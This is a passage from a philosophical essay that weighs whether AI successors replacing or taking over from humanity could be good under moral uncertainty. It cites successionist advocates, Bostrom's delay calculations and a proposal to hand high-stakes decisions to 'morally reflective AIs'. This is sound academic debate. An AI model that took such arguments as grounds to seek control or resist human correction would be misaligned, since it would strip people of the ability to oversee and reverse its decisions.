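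None of these surveys asked people to compare a gentle replacement by happy AIs with a world of flourishing humans. Even if one had, the share who chose the AIs would show how people divide, whereas p is how confident one person should be about which side is right. Most free people in many societies once accepted slavery, and someone who set her credence by polling them would have made a terrible mistake.

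Other people's opinions can still be evidence. Suppose someone starts with p at 50% and learns that 85% of Americans want sentient AIs to be subservient. People would probably want that for their own safety even if the impartial view were true. If she thinks the result is three-quarters as likely under the impartial view as under the loyalist view, her p should fall to about 43%. A poll would change her p more if the respondents had thought hard about the question, had nothing to gain from the answer and hadn't copied one another. MacAskill and colleagues don't try to say how far disagreement should change anyone's moral beliefs.

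### Who wants AI to replace us?

Some of the people who have thought hardest about replacement want it to happen. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take humanity's place. Sigal Samuel, who attended, describes the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella compared humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, which may be the most precious thing in the universe. He suggested that if AI could carry consciousness much further, and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine, we should let it. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella called him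 brave.

Faggella's argument is close to the impartial view, but others reach the same conclusion for very different reasons. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, puts his faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. That seems to imply that highly intelligent machines with no experiences would be worth having too, so he might be happy with some versions of the Empty world. Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if humans didn't survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. This sounds more like loyalty combined with a broad idea of what counts as human than like the impartial view.

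Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, compares AIs to children. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned a child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". A loyalist could agree, since she might value humanity's history or the people in it rather than their DNA.

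Musk once told Page that he was pro-human, but he has since confused people about where he stands. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes his October 2026 post that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, thought Musk was endorsing machines replacing humans. His sentence leaves open what should happen to humans afterwards.

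Samuel opposes succession. Much like Williams, she argues that value is always value to someone and that humans are valuable to us. But she thinks people need a better answer than keeping humanity exactly as it is, since humans have always changed. David Shapiro, a writer who used to believe in succession, now opposes it but still finds the arguments for it compelling, as he explains in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Émile Torres thinks the debate has been too narrow. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that many people who reject succession by AI still want posthumans to replace our species, as long as the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves.

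Samuel thinks the wish for succession is becoming highly influential. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, thinks few people want succession, even in San Francisco. She distinguishes it from "handover", in which humans survive but AI decides where civilization goes. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover. Handover might lead to a Shared world that a loyalist who wants humans in charge would dislike, but its supporters aren't defending the Successor world.

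### Can we explain either view away?

Each side in the dispute over succession uses what philosophers call a debunking argument against the other. Each argues that the other side's conviction has a source that makes it no reason to think the view is true. Similarly, if you feel certain that a restaurant is excellent and then learn that a hypnotist planted the feeling, the restaurant may still be excellent, but your feeling is no longer a reason to think so.

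The argument against loyalty starts from evolution. Our ancestors did better if they sided with their relatives and their group, so we would feel attached to our own kind whether or not the attachment mattered morally. The feeling that humanity must continue is therefore poor evidence that it should.

But evolution can't have selected directly for loyalty to humans over other intelligent minds, because our ancestors mostly fought other humans and never had to make that choice. People probably came to feel loyal to all of humanity by reflecting on their loyalty to smaller groups and extending it. Sympathy seems to have a similar history. It probably began as care for children and companions, and total utilitarians have extended it to galaxies of AIs. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that evolution has shaped our values in general, including our belief that pain is bad. If an evolutionary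 origin discredits loyalty to humanity, it may also discredit the belief that welfare matters.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that impartiality escapes evolutionary debunking. They argue that natural selection would hardly have favoured people who cared as much about strangers as about their own children, so the idea that everyone's good counts equally probably comes from reason. Their argument seems partly right. It gives us some reason to trust that idea, but the impartial view also assumes that happiness is good and that more of it is better, and evolution could easily have produced the belief that happiness is good.

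The debunking argument should probably raise p a little. Suppose someone would put p at 70% if she felt no attachment to humanity, but lowers it to 50% because she does. If she becomes convinced that the feeling is no evidence, she should return to 70%, not 100%, because she still has her other reasons for doubting the impartial view. If she thinks there is an even chance that the debunking argument works, she should put p at about 60%.

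The evolutionary objection to loyalty also works only against loyalists who treat their loyalty as evidence of a moral truth. A mother who learns why evolution made her love her son has no reason to love him less, since she never took her love as evidence of anything. Williams seems to have thought of loyalty to humans in this way.

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why ideas about succession spread whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. They may be sad about becoming obsolete, afraid of extinction and worried about being on the wrong side of history. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves these tensions by making the builders heroes and the feared outcome a happy one. Existing ideas help it spread, such as that humans are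 cruel apes, that preferring humans is like racism, or that AIs are our children. Kulveit adds that chatbots can spread some of these ideas, such as by claiming to be conscious.

One commenter objected that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry that AI is dangerous, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. Kulveit accepted part of this. He believes that successionist ideologies are false but gives his reasons only briefly, in an appendix. One reason is that defenders of these ideologies slide from claiming that some kind of succession might one day be good to claiming that the kind we are likely to get would be good. The Successor world is by definition a good kind, so that criticism doesn't count against ranking it high.

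Kulveit's explanation fits AI researchers much better than it fits the impartial view. Jeremy Bentham was defending utilitarianism in the eighteenth century, so guilt about working on AI can't explain his view, and Shiller published his case for replacement in 2017, before the current AI boom. Someone who raised p because so many clever people at AI companies seem relaxed about human extinction should lower it again, but Kulveit gives little reason to lower it if she raised it because of Shiller's argument about future generations.

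Public opinion deserves the same kind of suspicion. The Sentience Institute found that 82% of Americans expected sentient machines to harm people, up from 69% in 2021. Over the same five years, the share who thought AIs should be treated with respect fell from about 75% to 63%. This share probably fell because people became frightened, since it would be surprising if conscious AIs had come to deserve less respect in that time.

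### Should moral doubt matter at all?

Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden would say that looking for the right p is a mistake. They accept that what we ought to do can depend on our beliefs about the facts. If you have good reason to think a glass contains water, you may give it to a thirsty friend, even if someone has secretly poisoned it. But they deny that what we ought to do depends in the same way on how likely we think each moral theory is. So they would say that if the loyalist view is true, someone 99% confident in the impartial view still ought to choose the Human-only world over the Successor world.

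Harman worries about people who are confidently wrong, such as a gangster who is certain that loyalty to his gang requires him to shoot a witness. If his credences determined what he ought to do, it would follow that he ought to shoot. Harman thinks the gangster is to blame for the belief as well as the shooting.

MacAskill and colleagues can agree that the shooting is wrong, because an act can be appropriate in their sense and still be wrong. But calling it appropriate may still seem too lenient. Andrew Sepielli, who also thinks moral uncertainty matters, argues that we should use the credences a person ought to have. The gangster had plenty of evidence that his victim's life mattered, so on Sepielli's account his certainty doesn't make the shooting appropriate. This reply works only if some credences in moral theories are more reasonable than others. It also means that someone can't make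 the Successor world appropriate just by talking herself into a high p.

Weatherson objects to the motive behind hedging. He argues that good people care about their friends or about suffering, and that caring instead about doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Someone who chose the Shared world only to protect herself against moral error might seem to care about neither the humans nor the AIs. Sepielli replies that hedging doesn't require this motive. A person torn between the two views may care about humanity and about the AIs' happiness but be unsure how much each matters, and she can choose the Shared world for the sake of both. Even if she does want to do the right thing, calling her a fetishist seems a bit harsh, since we usually admire people who stop to ask what is right when they don't know.

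MacAskill and Ord reply mainly by analogy with factual uncertainty. Weatherson thinks the analogy fails because someone ignorant of the facts can still care about the right things, whereas someone ignorant of morality may not. This is plausible for the gangster, but less so for someone who has read Shiller and Williams carefully and remains undecided. She cares about everything that either of them thinks is important, but doesn't know how to compare those things.

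If her credences never mattered, we also couldn't criticize some very strange choices. Suppose she is divided between the impartial view and the mild loyalist view, and she chooses the Empty world over the Successor world. Both of her theories condemn this. If the hostile loyalist view were true, she would have done the right thing, but only by luck, and it is hard to see what reason she could have had for her choice. MacAskill and colleagues want a theory that can explain what is wrong with it. They also point out that people have to act before they have settled hard moral questions. A government deciding whether to tax carbon can't wait for philosophers to agree about how much future people matter, and telling it to follow the true theory would be like telling an investor to buy the shares that will go up. Harman could answer that morality need not be easy to follow.

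A loyalist might reject the weighing for a different reason. To give loyalty a credence of 1 minus p, she has to step back from it and treat it as one hypothesis among others, and Williams doubted that we have a neutral standpoint from which to do that. He considered a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, and thought that if the man first checks whether morality permits him to favour his wife, he has had "one thought too many". A loyalist could say the same about anyone who needs to know p before deciding whether humanity should continue.

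But someone can be morally uncertain without taking a neutral point of view. The credence p is held by a particular human, who may love humanity and still wonder whether that love should decide what happens to 20 billion galaxies. The husband in Williams's example shouldn't hesitate to save his wife over one stranger, but if the choice were between her and a million strangers, stopping to think would hardly show that he didn't love her.

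The objection is harder to answer if loyalty isn't a belief. A football fan supports Arsenal without having some degree of confidence that Arsenal is the correct team to support. If loyalty to humanity is like that, it has no probability of being true, and 1 minus p can't be a credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter of their book to whether moral uncertainty makes sense if moral judgments are attitudes instead of beliefs. Krister Bykvist, who co-wrote the book, and Jonas Olson have argued that if moral judgments are attitudes, it is hard to explain how we can be more certain of some moral claims than of others.

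We could keep the arithmetic by letting p stand for how much a person cares about welfare compared with humanity's survival. Someone who cared about them equally would rank the five worlds the same way as someone with a credence of 50% does now. But she would have chosen her p instead of estimating it, and no survey or debunking argument could show that she was wrong.

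## Does the permanence of replacement count against it?

Someone who cares about welfare and about humanity's survival, but hasn't worked out how much each matters, might want more time to think before humanity ends. If people chose the Successor world and the loyalist view turned out to be right, nobody could correct the mistake.

The scores already account for permanence. The indifferent loyalist gives the Successor world 0 because humanity is gone for good, so taking off more points for permanence would count the same loss twice. The other worlds are permanent too. In the Human-only world, humans never fill the universe with happy AIs, so it scores only 1 point on the impartial view.

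Permanence matters when deciding whether to bring about the Successor world now or wait, which is a separate question from how the worlds rank. Waiting lets humans carry on for a while, and any of the five worlds could still follow, so it isn't the same as choosing the Human-only world. The Successor world could therefore rank high as an outcome even if choosing it today would be a mistake.

### What would it be worth to know?

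MacAskill and colleagues call an argument, an intuition, an experience or anything else "moral information" if it should change how confident you are in a fundamental moral claim. They calculate its value as the expected choiceworthiness of the decision you would make with it, minus that of the decision you would make without it.

The method comes from ordinary decisions. In their example, Jonny can rent an ice-cream stall by the beach for $10. He takes in $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains, and the two are equally likely, so renting earns him $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, he would earn $40 on sunny days and stay at home on rainy ones, which averages $20. The forecast is therefore worth $5, but it would be worth nothing if he were going to rent the stall regardless of the forecast.

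Suppose someone has p at 50% and uses the indifferent loyalist's scores on the best-world scale, where the gap between the Empty world and each view's best world is the same size. If only the Successor and Human-only worlds are possible, her best choice now has an expected score of 50.5. If she could find out which view was right before choosing, she would get 100 either way, a gain of 49.5 points, or nearly half of everything at stake.

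If the Shared world is also possible, she can get 94.5 without knowing anything more, so the value of moral knowledge falls to 5.5. With such a good compromise available, that value never rises above about 9 points, whatever p is.

Moral inquiry rarely ends in certainty, though. MacAskill and colleagues imagine the head of a foundation who has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens. She is 99% sure that the hens' conditions don't matter, but if they do, improving them would do far more good than buying nets. Knowing for certain whether they matter would be worth $3.7 million to her. If she thinks the balance of philosophical argument is right 90% of the time, studying it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth only about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because she would make the same grant whatever she found.

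The same thing happens with the five worlds. The table shows how many points an answer is worth to someone who starts with p at 50%. Each answer has the stated chance of being right, whichever view is true.

| Chance that the answer is right | Without the Shared world | With the Shared world |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 19.7 | 0 |
| 90% | 39.6 | 0 |
| 95% | 44.5 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 48.5 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 49.5 | 5.5 |

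When the Shared world is available, an answer with a 90% chance of being right is no use to her, because she would choose the Shared world whatever the answer was. To change her choice, an answer would have to move p above 98.9% or below 9.3%, and few philosophical arguments are reliable enough to justify that.

The exchange rate matters here too. On the human-world scale, which gives the Human-only world the same value under both views, choosing the Successor world at once averages 5,000 points. Knowing the answer first would average 5,050, only 1% more, because she would get 10,000 if the impartial view were right and 100 if the loyalist view were right. The gain is the same with or without the Shared world. So anyone who accepts this scale and has p at 50% has little reason to wait for moral knowledge.

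### The price of waiting

While people think, stars burn and nobody uses their energy. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many possible lives are lost as a result. He counted about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, and assumed that advanced technology could use each star to run 10²⁵ simulated human minds. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster then loses about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Counting only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

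Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to make speed urgent. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what they could support. He calculated that, for a total utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

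At that rate, waiting through a thousand years of moral philosophy would lose about a ten-thousandth of a point out of 100 on the impartial view. It would lose nothing on the loyalist view, because humans would be flourishing in the meantime. For someone with p at 50%, learning the truth for certain would be worth a wait of about 110 million years, even with the Shared world available.

The risk of an accident is a much stronger reason not to wait. If something kills everyone while they are still thinking, the result is the Empty world, which scores 0 on both views. Waiting for a certain answer is worthwhile only if the chance of such an accident is below 5.5% when the Shared world is available, or below 49.5% when it is not. A risk of one in 10,000 each year adds up to about 9.5% over a thousand years, so waiting that long would make sense only if the Shared world were unavailable.

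People might also never find the answer. If they have only a 20% chance of finding it, and otherwise end up as unsure as they are now, waiting is worth 1.1 points with the Shared world and 9.9 without it. The largest acceptable chance of an accident then falls to about 1.2% and 16%, respectively. *Option value*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the general point that an option can have value without having enough to justify delay.

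Delay is much worse on views that count only people who are alive now or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with such a view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will keep dying of old age until technology can prevent it. He returned to this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

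A reply on the forum LessWrong to critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes this outlook as a possible caucus in a moral parliament, not as the right view all things considered. The outlook also supports building superintelligence soon, which isn't the same as replacing humanity soon. If the development of superintelligence went well, present people might live for thousands of years, and any gradual decline of humanity would leave plenty of time to reconsider.

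### Keeping options open

In a 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom argued that moral uncertainty is itself a reason to keep our options open. We may be badly confused about which futures would be good, so we should protect our ability to find out and to act on what we learn.

The five worlds differ in how many options they leave open. A small human civilization can create AIs later. Once the AIs exist, humanity can still dwindle, but people can't go back to the Human-only world without killing a vast number of happy minds or somehow persuading them to die out. Once humanity is gone, the AIs can't bring it back.

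Suppose that p is 50% and that people will eventually learn which view is right. If humans wait and then choose, the average score is 100, ignoring any losses from waiting. If they create the AIs now but keep humanity going, the average is 95. Humanity can dwindle if the impartial view turns out to be right, which raises the score from 99 to 100, but the score stays at 90 if the loyalist view is right. If they choose the Successor world now, the average is 50. So people can begin filling the universe with happy AIs and keep thinking about whether humanity should continue, losing only five points compared with waiting. This plan is better than waiting if a small human civilization would have more than a 5% chance of destroying itself while it waited.

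All of this assumes that whoever makes the later decision will make it well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes a similar assumption, that our descendants can always choose to stop existing. Some people give this as a reason to prevent human extinction even if we aren't sure the future will be good. The post argues that a civilization wise and coordinated enough to end itself for moral reasons would probably not be the terrible kind that ought to. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks most future suffering would come from things going wrong by accident, after which compassionate people would no longer be in control.

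The same objection applies to waiting before replacing humanity. If a delay had a 3% chance of ending in the Suffering world, the fall from 100 to −100 would mean an expected loss of 6 points, more than the 5.5 points that certain knowledge is worth. One commenter on the post added that keeping options open works best when the options are your own, since humanity might think carefully for a million years and then do something you would have hated.

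Waiting may not keep the options open. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this century could lock in values, institutions and a division of resources that shape civilization indefinitely. In that case, someone would have to prevent the lock-in deliberately. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests ways to do this, including making explicitly temporary commitments, slowing the explosive growth of AI capabilities and preventing anyone from using advanced AI to become an autocrat.

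### Could the successors do the thinking?

In 2003, Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as one that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The Successor world need not do either. Its AIs come from Earth, and they could continue moral philosophy for the next billion years. If they are better at it than humans, replacement might speed up moral inquiry.

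This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that replacement would end the search for moral truth. But the AIs would be less able to act on some of the answers. They could change how many new minds they made if they found that they should have been average utilitarians, whereas any discovery that the loyalist had been right would come after humanity was gone.

Perhaps the AIs could bring humanity back. They might keep human genomes and libraries, and raise a new generation of humans on a restored Earth. For a loyalist who cares that creatures like us exist, this might nearly make up for the gap. But if she cares about an unbroken line of people who inherit a world from their parents and pass it on, no later act can repair the break. One plan, then, is to replace humanity now and rely on the AIs to restore it if necessary. With p at 50%, a restored humanity would have to score at least 90 on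 the loyalist view for this plan to match creating AIs and keeping humans.

The AIs would also need a reason to restore humanity. If loyalty to humanity is a reason only for humans, the AIs may have none, even if they conclude that the last humans made a dreadful mistake. People could try to prevent this by making the AIs promise to bring humanity back, but the AIs would have to keep to that promise for as long as they took to work out whether replacement was a mistake.

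The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the strongest recent case for letting AIs eventually make most high-stakes decisions, in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post written while visiting Forethought. The post argues that AIs could be wiser, kinder and quicker than people. Even if humans learned the moral truth, they might not act on it, just as many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. If that is right, waiting for humans to find the moral truth is worth less than the calculations above suggest.

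The post sets demanding conditions for a handoff. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly scheming, that they are good at philosophy and that they will change their values in response to better arguments. The AIs should also have done well at lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company. After the handoff, they would pursue whatever is objectively best or, if nothing is, a reasonable compromise among the values that people would hold after careful reflection.

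Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that a handoff is irreversible by arguing that leaving power with humans carries a similar risk, since humans have often locked in harmful institutions for a very long time. It isn't obvious that leaving power with humans, who might later hand it to AIs, is safer than the reverse. Ideally, an early handoff would include a legal process, a little like a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control.

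This reply works only while there are humans to take control back. The post suggests a compromise, a version of the Shared world, in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Someone could accept all the post's arguments for trusting AIs with moral questions and still want humanity to survive, because the AIs might conclude after humans were gone that humanity should have survived.

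### Is delay a utilitarian idea?

People who want to slow AI down often argue that a catastrophe would destroy an enormous future, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. This utilitarian-sounding argument works well for an asteroid that would leave a dead planet, but less well for AIs that would replace us, because they might go on to build a civilization as valuable as ours would have been. If they did, the remaining loss would be the human species itself, and total utilitarianism gives no weight to which species is happy. By this reasoning, much of the support for delay comes from loyalty to humanity, whether or not its supporters realize it.

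The interests of people alive today don't clearly favour delay either. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year pause would lead to around 600 million more. If the pause reduced the chance of AI killing everyone from 2% to 1%, it would save about 80 million lives on average. The comparison would favour a pause if the danger were much greater, or if AI were slower to cure ageing.

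A utilitarian can still have a reason to wait, because nobody knows whether the AIs we are likely to build would have good lives. Information is most useful when an AI civilization could turn out either better or worse than a human one, though defenders of speed sometimes cite that uncertainty as an objection to waiting. Suppose a future run by AIs is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0, and one run by humans is certain to be worth 50. The two are equally good on average. If people first found out which kind of AIs they had built, they could choose the AI future when it was worth 100 and the human future when it wasn't, for an average of 75. Even someone with no loyalty to humanity should be willing to wait a long time for that improvement.

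This reason for waiting disappears once people know that the AIs are conscious and will live well, as they do in the Successor world. A total utilitarian who was sure of that, and of total utilitarianism, would have nothing left to learn and so no reason to wait.
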